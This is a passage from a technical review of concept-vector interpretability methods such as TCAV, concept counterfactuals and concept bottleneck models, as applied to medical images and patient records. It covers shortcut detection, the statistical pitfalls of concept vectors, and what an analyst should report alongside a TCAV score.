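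Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) used measurements of heart function as concepts in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*. Their network detects coronary artery disease from the outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle in 50 frames of one heartbeat. The data came from 10,816 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 778 of them had the disease. The network reached a C statistic of 0.78. Within a group of 5,000 people without the disease, Clough and colleagues trained a vector for each measurement to separate the 1,000 people with the highest values from the 1,000 with the lowest.

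| Concept | Share of test cases with positive sensitivity | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate (how fast the heart fills) | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate (how fast it empties) | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction (share of blood pumped out) | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low filling rate from the atrium's contraction | 58.2% | 0.005 |

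All five signs of poor heart function raised the logit for disease on average, as a cardiologist would expect. Their ranking is harder to interpret because the vector for slow filling may partly represent age. Clough and colleagues chose the two groups by the measurement alone, and hearts fill more slowly with age.

Their network can also turn a point in its latent space back into outlines of the heart. When they moved one patient's data along the vector for a low ejection rate, the heart's contraction visibly changed. This is good evidence that the vector represents how the heart empties, but they did not use a second method to test how much the classifier depends on it. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) later applied a version of TCAV that searches for concepts automatically to a network trained to outline the heart.

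The recent study *ICON decomposition* examined a network that used brain scans to distinguish binge drinkers from other middle-aged and older people. It was 60 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had detected an effect of alcohol on the brain. They measured how much of the variation in each layer was explained by 30 concepts considered together, instead of giving each concept its own vector. The analysis identified sex as a shortcut, and the paper reports that independent checks confirmed its findings. A second network, which estimates a person's age from a brain scan, showed no substantial shortcut among the same concepts.

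### Kidney injury in patient records

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) define a concept such as "infection" as a sequence of events within a stretch of time, because a patient's record has no picture of it. Their network processes an intensive-care record hour by hour and predicts whether the patient will have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours. The records covered 47,296 adults and had 70,770 variables. The network reached a C statistic of 0.80.

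The researchers defined the concept of harm from anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) using a rule that selects patients with normal kidney function who then received an NSAID and later had a kidney injury. The comparison patients also had a kidney injury but received no NSAID beforehand, so the vector should represent what is different about the NSAID cases. The researchers also matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, deaths in hospital and the time from admission to the injury.

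Mincu and colleagues trained the vector for acute kidney injury (AKI) on activations from the 24 hours before the injury. When they used only the final hour, the classifier did worse at other times, probably because it had learned details of that hour. They then computed the sensitivity at every hour of a new patient's stay, using the gradient of the predicted probability instead of the logit. A probability hardly moves when it is near 0 or 1, so the sensitivity is largest around the time when the prediction changes. They therefore suggest using the method when an alert goes off.

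They tried four concepts:

- **Kidney injury itself.** The sensitivity was always positive. This was a deliberate sanity check, since the concept is nearly the same as the outcome.
- **NSAIDs.** The effect on the prediction was small and less clear. The rule did not establish that the drug had caused the injury.
- **Antibiotics**, as a sign of infection. These did influence the prediction. Some antibiotics can harm the kidneys directly, so the vector may combine the infection with its treatment.
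- **Sex.** No classifier could reliably tell the activations of men and women apart. Mincu and colleagues warn that this does not prove that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

The results mostly confirmed known risk factors, but the researchers checked them unusually carefully. In artificial records where one concept determined the outcome and another had no effect, only the first concept had sensitivities clearly different from zero. The researchers also shuffled the concept labels 1,000 times to see how well a classifier could do by chance.

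For comparison, the study also ranked single variables with two older methods. One deletes a variable and measures the change in the prediction, and the other uses the gradient. The two 15-variable lists shared little beyond creatinine and urea, which are blood tests of kidney function. The gradient list also included an antibiotic, which somewhat supports the antibiotic result. A clinician reviewed the concepts and results, but nobody tested whether they would help doctors prevent an injury.

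### Searching thousands of words for shortcuts

In all the studies above, the researchers had to think of a concept before they could test it. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, test up to 20,000 common English words at once, along with medical terms. Their method explains large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. As in some methods from the previous section, a separate vision-language model scores how well each photograph matches each word, and a linear regression turns the scores into a concept vector. A word's sensitivity is the average rate at which the log-probability of the answer "malignant" rises along its vector. The researchers repeat the analysis on resampled sets of photographs and keep a word only if its sensitivity differs significantly from zero after a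 Bonferroni correction, which for 20,000 words requires a p-value below 0.0000025.

The whole search took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds.

Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain why, in earlier research, adding example photographs to the prompt had made GPT-4o better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. Their method needs gradients, which commercial models don't provide, so they used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model that showed a similar pattern.

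"Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", the medical terms for bleeding under the skin, were among the words that raised the probability of "malignant". The photographs that best matched the vectors for these words showed the blue or purple ink dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. For dark skin, at least one of the two words was significant whether or not the prompt included examples. For light skin, neither remained significant when the prompt included examples.

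To test this, the researchers added four purple dots to computer-generated pictures of skin and measured the change in the model's answer. As they had predicted, the dots affected the answer for dark skin with both prompts, but for light skin only when the prompt had no examples. Other researchers had already shown that skin classifiers can rely on ink. The new finding was that this reliance depends on the prompt and the patient's skin colour.

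A larger OpenFlamingo model had a different weakness. Words such as "neck", "collar" and "teeth" lowered the probability of "malignant", and the matching photographs showed lesions on the face or neck. "Hair" also lowered it, and its matching photographs showed scalps. When tested on generated pictures, the model gave faces and scalps a lower probability of "malignant" than plain skin. This bias could cause it to miss cancers on parts of the body that get a lot of sun.

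These follow-up tests are a strength, but they show less than the paper's discussion suggests. The discussion describes identical lesions on different backgrounds, whereas the appendix states that the generated pictures contained no lesions. The tests therefore show that ink, faces and scalps change the model's output on healthy skin, but not how often they would change it for a real melanoma. The pictures of faces and plain skin also came from an image generator and may differ in more than the part of the body. Adding ink to photographs of real lesions, and removing it, would be a better test.

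On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" ranked among the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal images. The images that best matched it showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Janizek and colleagues did not report an editing test for this concept, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the model relied on the wires.

They also tested the method on simple drawings, after training models to rely to different degrees on features such as colour or shape. For six of the eight pairs of features, the sensitivities followed the true effects well, with correlations above 0.6. The method failed for the two pairs about position (left or right, and top or bottom), so it would be a poor way to find out whether a model relies on a marker's place in the corner of an X-ray. The researchers also helped the method on two of the six successful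 pairs, "empty or filled" and "striped or solid", by replacing the expected words, which were not significant, with words from the top of the list, such as "loops" and "bars".

In the most useful experiment, one feature was evidence against the label "positive" in training but appeared with that label in the test images. The concept vectors gave the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for a method that only correlates each word with the model's output. Hospitals often explain a model with images that differ from its training data, so this result is a strong argument for using the model's gradients. When the training and test images were alike, the correlation method did slightly better.

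### From one artefact to all the images that contain it

Once an auditor suspects a shortcut, she needs to know which training images contain it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use a concept vector to find them. They start with a few images that show the artefact, such as a plaster next to a mole, and train a vector on them. They then rank the other images by their position along the vector. A person checks the top-ranked images and corrects their labels, which are used to train a better vector for the next round.

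The same vector can mark where an artefact lies in an image, as Pahde and colleagues show for rulers and plasters on skin photographs and pacemakers on chest X-rays. The vector cannot outline an artefact that has no specific location, such as a slight colour shift from a different scanner. They applied the procedure to four medical tasks, including one with electrocardiograms, and then used the labels to retrain or correct the networks. They report that this made the networks more robust. The correction also tests whether the networks had relied on the artefacts, since removing an unused shortcut should change little.

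### Training a network towards a finding

Corbetta and colleagues use concept vectors during training to push a network towards a real sign of disease. They hope this will make it rely less on shortcuts, including ones that nobody has noticed. The training images need no concept labels. For retinopathy, the concept was microaneurysms, and they derived the vector from 128 pairs of the pasted images described in the previous section.

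Training normally minimises a penalty for wrong answers. Corbetta and colleagues add a second penalty, equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between an image's activations and the concept vector, so it is smallest when the two point the same way. For example, if a layer has two activations and the concept vector is (1, 0), an image with activations (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.4. If training moves the activations to (4, 3), the penalty falls to 0.2. With several concepts, the penalty uses the angle to the nearest combination of their vectors.

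To test the method, they added artificial markers to the training photographs so that the markers predicted whether the eye was healthy. In one set of test photographs they swapped the markers, so a network that relied on them would usually be wrong. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four networks trained with perfectly reliable markers.

| Network | Swapped markers: ordinary training | Swapped markers: with concept penalty | No markers: ordinary training | No markers: with concept penalty |
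|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

The penalty reduced the networks' reliance on the markers, but when the markers were swapped, three of the four networks still scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. ResNet152, the largest, hardly changed. InceptionV3 improved most with swapped markers but lost 13 points on photographs without markers. Corbetta and colleagues note that none of these differences was statistically significant for any single network. They also checked the penalty with saliency maps for a ResNet50, and in their examples it moved the bright areas away from the markers.

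The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Developers usually tune such settings on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Here, those data contained the same markers, so tuning favoured settings that let the network rely on them, and the method gave little protection. Corbetta and colleagues got better results with settings from an experiment on simple drawings. A developer who does not know what the shortcut is will need data from another hospital to choose the strength.

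They also tested networks on five retinal datasets from elsewhere, without artificial markers. The penalty raised the average balanced accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, while accuracy on the original dataset fell from 96.8 to 94.7 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant but too small to matter in a clinic, since both networks were only a little better than guessing on the new data. Applying a correction based on concept vectors after ordinary training gave 59.8 per cent, and combining it with the penalty gave 61.2 per cent.

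It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the vector representing microaneurysms. The method worked best when the researchers computed the vector once, at the start of training, and never updated it. The network's activations change during training, so by the end the old vector may no longer represent microaneurysms. Any fixed direction might protect the network somewhat by limiting what it can learn. Comparing the method with a penalty based on a random vector would settle the question, but this was not among the three alternatives Corbetta and colleagues tested.

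## How concept vectors mislead, and the tests that catch it

The results in the previous section assume that a vector labelled "haemorrhage" or "irregular streaks" represents that finding and little else. *Explaining Explainability* reviews papers that used concept vectors, several of them on medical images, including the skin-lesion study by Lucieri and colleagues. It reports that almost none had checked whether their vectors mixed several concepts or changed with the layer or the position in the image. A misleading TCAV score looks like a sound one and can pass the t-test, so an analyst has to test for each problem separately.

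### The choice of non-concept examples

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the photographs with haemorrhages had mean activations of (3, 1), the non-concept examples had mean activations of (1, 1), and the TCAV score was 0.75. In the table, only the non-concept examples change, while the network, the haemorrhage photographs and the four test photographs stay the same.

| Mean of the non-concept examples | Direction of the CAV | Photographs with positive sensitivity | TCAV score |
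|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | A, B, D | 0.75 |
| (2, 2) | (1, −1) | A, D | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | (1, 2) | A, B, C, D | 1.0 |

In the second row, haemorrhages seem to have no consistent effect on the grade, but in the third they raise its logit in every photograph. The two vectors are 108 degrees apart.

None of the three scores is a mistake, because each vector describes a different change. If the non-concept examples are healthy eyes, the vector also picks up other differences between diseased and healthy eyes. Using eyes with mild retinopathy instead removes many of those differences. In 2025, Schnoor and colleagues pointed out that the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and that earlier research had largely overlooked it. Retraining the vector repeatedly does not reveal the problem, because every run draws its non-concept examples from the same pool.

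*Explaining Explainability* tests this on a melanoma classifier with a C statistic of 0.91. The researchers trained CAVs for 12 clinical findings, using 70 images for each. When the non-concept examples were random skin images, the linear classifiers recognised the findings with an accuracy of only 50 to 65 per cent. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the finding raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent, but it also changed what the vectors represented. The vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for its opposite, irregular blood vessels. The researchers suspect this is because both vectors start from the same non-concept images, in which case both partly represent the presence of visible vessels.

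The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. Irregular findings raised the logit for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores were consistent across layers whichever set of non-concept examples was used. The researchers still concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the clinical findings. A score that matches clinical expectations is therefore weak evidence that the vector is sound.

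The best remedy is to decide which change the score should describe, choose non-concept examples to match, and repeat the analysis with a second defensible set. If the score is above 0.5 with one set and below it with the other, the analyst should report both results and draw no general conclusion about the finding.

### Concept examples from different datasets

The direction of a concept vector also depends on where the concept examples come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two public image collections to compute CAVs for a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. For 32 fairly common concepts, the vectors from both collections were good at separating images with the concept from images without it, with mean C statistics of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity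 below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and for "rock" the similarity was slightly negative.

Ramaswamy's team suspects that differences between the image collections explain the low similarity between the vectors. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12 per cent of one collection's images and 0.5 per cent of the other's. The TCAV scores may still agree, since two dissimilar vectors can both raise a logit. Random error can also push two estimates of the same direction far apart in a layer with thousands of activations. An analyst can measure that error by splitting one dataset in half and comparing the vectors learned from each half.

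Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. For a retinopathy network, this means photographs of similar patients taken with similar cameras.

### One finding inside the vector for another

When findings occur together, nothing in the calculation identifies which of them the analyst meant. Suppose that haemorrhages shift a layer's activations by (1, 0), that microaneurysms shift them by (0, 1), and that an eye with both shows the sum. If 90 per cent of the haemorrhage photographs also show microaneurysms, compared with 10 per cent of the non-concept examples, the difference of means is

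(1, 0) + (0.9 − 0.1) × (0, 1) = (1, 0.8).

With this vector, all four photographs have a positive sensitivity, and the TCAV score for haemorrhages rises from 0.75 to 1 entirely because of microaneurysms. The second term would be zero if microaneurysms were equally common in both sets, which is why Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other findings in their retinopathy study.

*Explaining Explainability* demonstrates the problem with computer-drawn shapes. In one version of the training data, only triangles could be red. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour had no bearing on the label. The score was not high when any shape could be red. The paper attributes the high score to overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". It argues that the network probably did not rely on colour, because it classified every striped triangle in the test images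 correctly. But if all the red objects in those images were also triangles, a network could have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing it on a red striped square would have shown whether it did.

Comparing the angles between concept vectors can reveal overlap. The researchers computed the cosine similarity for every pair of concepts, using vectors trained with different random images. When red and triangles always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar as vectors trained repeatedly for a single concept. Concepts that excluded each other had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". An analyst should list which findings ought to be similar or opposed, and check whether the vectors match.

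A more direct check uses photographs that show microaneurysms but no haemorrhages. If these lie further along the haemorrhage vector than photographs with neither finding, the vector also represents microaneurysms. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a similar idea to define hard accuracy, a linear classifier's accuracy on examples that lack the usual accompanying cue. For a horse classifier, these would be images of horses outside pastures. If hard accuracy is much lower than ordinary accuracy, the vector partly represents the pasture.

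The same paper gives a reason to prefer a classifier to a difference of means here. If 99 of 100 concept examples contain the cue, the one exception hardly changes the mean, but a classifier trained on varied examples can learn to rely on the cue less.

In medicine, the photographs needed for these checks may be scarce. If 300 photographs show haemorrhages and 290 also show microaneurysms, only 10 show haemorrhages without microaneurysms. Those 10 may come from unusual patients, perhaps with another disease, and differ in other ways. Six findings can combine in 64 ways, most of which will be rare or missing.

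Corbetta and colleagues create the missing combinations by pasting lesions onto healthy photographs. This works only if the lesions are varied enough. When they took the lesions for each pasted image from a single source photograph, linear classifiers could hardly tell the images with lesions from those without. Results were much better with five source photographs and better still with ten. The team notes that good separation is necessary but does not prove that a vector is meaningful.

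### Layers that disagree

A TCAV score describes one layer, but people usually want to know about the whole network. In the network trained on coloured shapes, the concept "cross" influenced one class positively in one layer and negatively in the next. Linear classifiers recognised crosses with more than 93 per cent accuracy in both layers.

Part of the reason is that many networks replace negative activations with zero between layers. Suppose a step along a CAV adds 2 to an activation. If the activation was 1, it becomes 3, and the next layer receives 2 more than before. If it was −1, it becomes 1, and the next layer receives only 1 more. No single vector in the next layer can reproduce both changes. *Explaining Explainability* proves that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only under conditions that a real network is unlikely to meet.

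Different layers may also represent different aspects of a concept. When the researchers generated images to match the vectors for "car", the vectors from early layers gave box-like shapes and those from later layers gave recognisable parts of cars.

Outright contradictions between layers are uncommon, but partial disagreement is fairly common. In the network for coloured shapes, at least a quarter of the layers indicated a different direction of influence from the rest in 23 per cent of concept-class combinations. In a network for everyday photographs, the figure was 14 per cent.

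In the melanoma classifier, rulers seemed to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in a later one. The linear classifiers in these layers were almost equally accurate, so there was no reason to trust one layer over the other. The researchers rightly drew no conclusion about rulers. Averaging the scores would have hidden the conflict. To get an answer that doesn't depend on the choice of layer, an auditor can add a ruler to real photographs and remove it again, checking how the prediction changes.

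### Position in the image

In a convolutional network, the most common type in the studies above, a layer's activations form a grid whose positions roughly match positions in the image. If the grid is 14 × 14 with 512 channels, a CAV has 512 entries for each of the 196 positions. If every concept example shows haemorrhages on the left, the CAV's entries for the right may be close to zero, so the TCAV score would hardly reflect the right half of the retina.

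To map where a concept vector is sensitive, the analyst squares the 512 entries at each of the 196 positions, adds them up and takes the square root. The results are called spatial norms. In the melanoma classifier's early layers, the map for dark image corners was brightest in the corners, as it should be. The map for dark borders was bright only at the top, so the vector represented borders poorly elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images made the linear classifier more accurate but barely changed the map.

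A concept vector's dependence on position can also be useful. The researchers trained one vector for stripes on the left of the image and another for stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vector scored high, while the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors. An ophthalmologist could use the same method to test whether a network treats haemorrhages near the centre of the retina differently from those at the edge.

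### What the t-test leaves out

With enough runs, even a negligible departure from 0.5 passes the t-test. If 500 runs have a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then

t = (0.51 − 0.5) / (0.05 / √500) ≈ 4.5,

which is significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. With ten runs, the same mean and standard deviation give a t of only 0.6. The analyst should therefore decide in advance how far from 0.5 a score must be to matter, and report the score as well as the p-value.

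The runs are also not fully independent, because in the standard procedure each run uses new non-concept examples but the same concept images and the same photographs from the class. Training 500 vectors on one set of haemorrhage photographs is like measuring one patient's blood pressure 500 times, which gives a very precise average but little information about other patients.

To include the missing uncertainty, the analyst should resample both the concept images and the class's photographs, keeping each patient's images together. If resampling the haemorrhage photographs typically moved the mean score by 0.08 (an invented figure), a mean of 0.51 would not be evidence of an effect.

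The number of runs can even change the expected score. In their work on the smooth TCAV score, Schnoor and colleagues show that dividing the images among more runs makes each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose one photograph's sensitivity, estimated from all the images at once, has an expected value two standard errors above zero. The chance that the estimate is positive is then 0.98. If an analyst divides the images among 4 runs, the standard error in each run doubles and the chance falls to 0.84. With 16 runs it is 0.69. Two analysts with the same network and images could therefore report quite different scores if they used different numbers of runs.

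Researchers disagree about how to handle unstable TCAV scores and concept vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of images each to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable vector, they recommend a single run with as many images as possible. Schnoor's team prefers to use a single vector and suggests dividing each photograph's sensitivity by its standard error. Either approach is defensible if the analyst reports how many runs were done and how many images each one used.

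### Encoded but not used

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it can be high for a finding that a layer encodes but the network does not use. Suppose that haemorrhages affect only the first of two activations and the later layers use only the second. The gradient is then (0, 1) for every photograph, and haemorrhages do not affect the network's output. But if the haemorrhage photographs are slightly brighter than the others, and brightness affects the second activation, the CAV might be (1, 0.02) instead of (1, 0). Every sensitivity would then be 0.02, and the TCAV score would be 1.

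The t-test does not catch this error if every run uses the same bright photographs. Sensitivities that are not clearly larger than those for random vectors are a warning sign.

Even an accurate sensitivity describes only the effect of a very small change in the concept. Suppose the logit for "moderate" is 4a − a², where a is the amount of haemorrhage in a photograph. A few haemorrhages raise this logit, but more of them lower it beyond a = 2, as might happen when an eye starts to look severely diseased. At a = 3 the rate of change is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so TCAV counts haemorrhages as evidence against the grade, even though removing them all would lower the logit from 3 to 0.

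Researchers can test a concept's effect on a prediction by changing the network's activations or the input image and running the network again. Taking larger steps along the concept vector is easy, but it can produce activations that no real photograph would. Ramaswamy's team suggests generating images with and without the concept, which shows the effect of changing the input.

They also question whether networks could use some concepts at all. In their tests, toilets were harder to recognise than bathrooms, which casts doubt on an explanation that seems to imply a network recognises a toilet and concludes that the room is a bathroom. On a measure of how well a linear model can recognise something, the median was 7.6 per cent for a widely used set of concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes that these concepts are supposed to explain. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to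 learn than the class being explained.

That rule is a little strict, because a network can combine many weak signs. But low accuracy is still a warning, and it occurs mainly with clinical findings. In the melanoma study, linear classifiers recognised rulers, dark corners and dark borders with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy, well above their accuracy for clinical findings. TCAV may therefore be better at testing for obvious shortcuts than at confirming that a model uses the same signs as a dermatologist.

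### Tampering with the examples

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, show that someone can also produce misleading results on purpose. Their attack leaves the network unchanged and alters each pixel value in the concept images by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This moves the images' activations towards the average for unrelated images, so the resulting vector no longer represents the concept. Another version moves them towards the average for a different concept.

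After the attack, scales seemed much less important to a network's recognition of snakes, and corgis seemed important to its recognition of honeycombs. Brown and Kvinge measured the average size of the sensitivities instead of the share that were positive. The attack worked even though they repeated each test with 70 sets of non-concept examples, so repeated training offers no protection. The attacker does not need the exact network either, because images of stripes altered to mislead one network also made stripes seem unimportant for zebras in two networks of different designs. The attack's effect varied, and in one layer it hardly changed the result for green snakes.

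A vendor could use this method to hide a shortcut, for example by supplying an auditor with altered photographs of rulers. The auditor's best defence is to collect her own examples. She can also sort other photographs by their similarity to the vector, as Kim and colleagues do. If photographs with rulers don't come near the top, the vector is unusable, whatever the cause.

Schnoor and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that manipulates the concept vector directly to push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. The attack works on activations and represents a worst case, so it does not show that anyone could get the same result by selecting real photographs.

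### What to report with a TCAV score

Readers should give a TCAV score little weight unless the analyst also reports the following items. The last is the hardest to provide and the most informative.

- The number of concept and non-concept examples, the patients, hospitals and cameras they came from, and who labelled them.
- How often other findings appear in each set.
- The score with at least one other reasonable set of non-concept examples.
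- The score in every layer tested, and whether the analyst chose the layers in advance.
- The linear classifier's accuracy on new patients, including some who have the finding without its usual companions.
- The similarity between vectors for related findings, alongside the similarity between repeated vectors for one finding.
- For convolutional networks, a map of the positions that the vector covers.
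- The number of runs, the images used in each, what changed between runs, and the spread of the scores.
- Every concept and class tested, including those with no significant result, and the correction for multiple tests.
- The size of the sensitivities, compared with those for random vectors.
- The change in the prediction when someone adds the finding to real images or removes it.

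## Counterfactuals expressed in clinical concepts

A counterfactual image shows what would change a prediction, but a person still has to name the change. In DeGrave's skin audit, that took two dermatologists about 24 hours each. A TCAV score starts from a named finding, but it summarises how predictions for a whole class of photographs respond to a very small change in that finding, so an ophthalmologist can't use it to work out how much less haemorrhage would have changed one patient's grade. Some methods therefore search for the counterfactual among named concepts, which gives explanations such as "the network would have recognised this rash if the photograph had been less blurred".

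### Searching a bank of concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from an image that a network has misclassified. Their method, CCE, works as follows:

1. Build a bank of concept vectors. Train a CAV for each concept from about 100 images with it and 100 without it, and drop any concept that the linear classifier recognises with less than 70 per cent accuracy. Of 170 general concepts, such as snow, stripes and blur, 168 passed.
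2. Scale each vector so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept seen in the training images.
3. Give every concept a weight, add the weighted vectors to the activations of the misclassified image, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

   −log(probability of the correct class) + α × (sum of the absolute weights) + β × (length of the list of weights, treated as a vector)

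5. After each adjustment, pull back any weight that has passed its limit. The search may not add a concept that the image already shows, remove one that it lacks, or exceed the largest amount seen in training.

A negative weight means less of the concept would have helped. The α term keeps most weights at or near zero, as the L1 distance does in a search on patient records. The limits in step 5 are meant to keep the explanations plausible. Without them, the search's explanation for one mistake was to add water to a picture that already showed water.

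The weights are larger than needed to correct the mistake. Wachter's search aims for a chosen output, whereas this one continues as long as the gain in confidence outweighs the penalty on larger weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network choosing between two diagnoses gives the correct one a logit of −1, and that removing one unit of blur would raise the logit by 6. A weight of −0.17 would bring the probability to 0.5. With the paper's usual settings (α = 0.1 and β = 0.01), the search continues to about −0.83, where the probability is 0.98. An analyst who wants to know how much less blur would have been enough can shrink the weights afterwards until the prediction is about to flip back.

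### Tests on animals, skin and chests

To test CCE against known answers, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with planted shortcuts. In one, every training photograph of a dog also showed snow, so when the network failed to recognise a dog without snow, the correct explanation was the absence of snow. Across the 20 networks, CCE ranked the planted concept among its top three for 95 per cent of the mistakes, compared with 2 per cent for random choices. Ranking concepts by conceptual sensitivity found it 0.3 per cent of the time, although that measure was not meant to explain single images. A simpler version of CCE, which tries each concept alone at full strength, reached 91 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking a large step along each vector, and only a little from combining concepts.

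The first medical test used a network that sorts skin photographs into 114 conditions with only 20 per cent accuracy. The researchers added eight concepts to the bank, including dark skin, hair and several kinds of blur, most of them learned from 25 pairs of images. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 photographs of the lightest skin types and 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 test photographs of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative weights.

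This fits the imbalance in the data, but the test lacks a comparison. The limits let the search remove dark skin only from photographs that show it, so the concept might also rank high for conditions with many dark-skinned training examples. Running CCE on mistakes in such a condition would show whether it does.

CCE also produced explanations such as "water" and "ashcan" for skin photographs. Abid and colleagues suspect that the vectors for these concepts resemble some relevant texture that the concept bank lacks. They suggest that users can discard such explanations, but users would then be choosing explanations by how convincing they look.

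The second medical test used a network trained only on frontal chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The test images were 150 side-view X-rays from another hospital that the network had misclassified. In all 150, "lateral view" had the most negative weight. This answer is surely right, but the problem was easy to find because anybody who looked at the images would have noticed it.

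CCE needs the correct label, so in this form it is a tool for developers investigating known mistakes. The formula would work equally well with any other target class, such as the next grade of retinopathy, which would give a counterfactual for a new patient. The search changes activations and produces no image. It also has the same weaknesses as concept vectors, such as mixing several findings in one vector. If CCE attributes a mistake to blur, a developer can check this by photographing the lesion again in better focus.

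### Moving an X-ray along a concept vector

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, generate counterfactual images with a chest X-ray autoencoder. They train a linear classifier in its latent space to separate 250 X-rays with a finding from 250 without it. Adding the resulting vector to the encoding of a patient's X-ray and decoding the result produces an image with the finding exaggerated, and subtracting the vector reduces the finding. The vector for cardiomegaly, for example, makes the heart larger when added and smaller when subtracted.

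The changed regions were compared with boxes that mark the finding on the X-ray, to test whether the changes occur in the right place. The score is the area shared by the changed region and the box, divided by the total area they cover. The table compares the concept-vector method with Latent Shift, which follows a classifier's gradient instead. Each concept vector is the average of several vectors learned from X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or from Stanford's CheXpert collection.

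| Finding | Latent Shift | NIH vectors | CheXpert vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Effusion | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 | – |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 | – |

The concept vectors did better only for cardiomegaly, and only when they came from the NIH data. The heart is in about the same place on every X-ray, so a vector that changes the same region in every patient can match the boxes well. Atelectasis and nodules can appear in many parts of the lung, and Maksudov and colleagues add that the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly.

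They also compared the atelectasis vectors from the two datasets. The average cosine similarity between single vectors was 0.10, which they call very high for a space with so many dimensions. Random vectors had a similarity of about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so 0.10 is above chance. But it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so a step along one vector moves the X-ray only a tenth as far along the other. If two hospitals each computed one vector, they would be making almost unrelated changes to X-rays and calling both atelectasis.

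Much of this disagreement is random error, because vectors from the same dataset hardly agree better. The paper's average for NIH is 0.27, but that figure appears to include the perfect similarity of each vector to itself. Leaving those out gives about 0.18 for NIH and 0.13 for CheXpert. A standard correction for noise then gives

0.10 / √(0.18 × 0.13) ≈ 0.65,

a rough estimate of how similar the two directions would be if each came from unlimited X-rays. Averaging ten vectors per dataset already raised the similarity to 0.41. The datasets therefore seem to share a good part of a direction for atelectasis, but a single vector from 500 X-rays is mostly noise.

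Two features of the study limit what it shows about explaining diagnoses. Maksudov and colleagues used disease labels in place of concepts, so "more cardiomegaly" repeats the diagnosis instead of giving a reason for it. The method also has no diagnostic classifier, so its images show only what the autoencoder associates with a label.

### Models that predict the findings first

A concept bottleneck model, like the one Storås and Sundgaard trained for retinopathy, makes the search unnecessary. It computes the diagnosis from the findings it has predicted, so a user can change a finding and see the new diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis on 36,369 knee X-rays. They gave one layer of an ordinary network ten units and trained each to match a finding that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space.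 The resulting counterfactuals again describe the model, not the patient, and take the form "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis".

On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. Replacing two of the predicted findings with the radiologists' scores reduced the error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the findings from the standard network with linear classifiers, as one would for a CAV, but these were less accurate than the bottleneck (an error of 0.68 against 0.53). Explanations based on CAVs are limited by how well the network already represents the findings, whereas a bottleneck model is trained to predict them.

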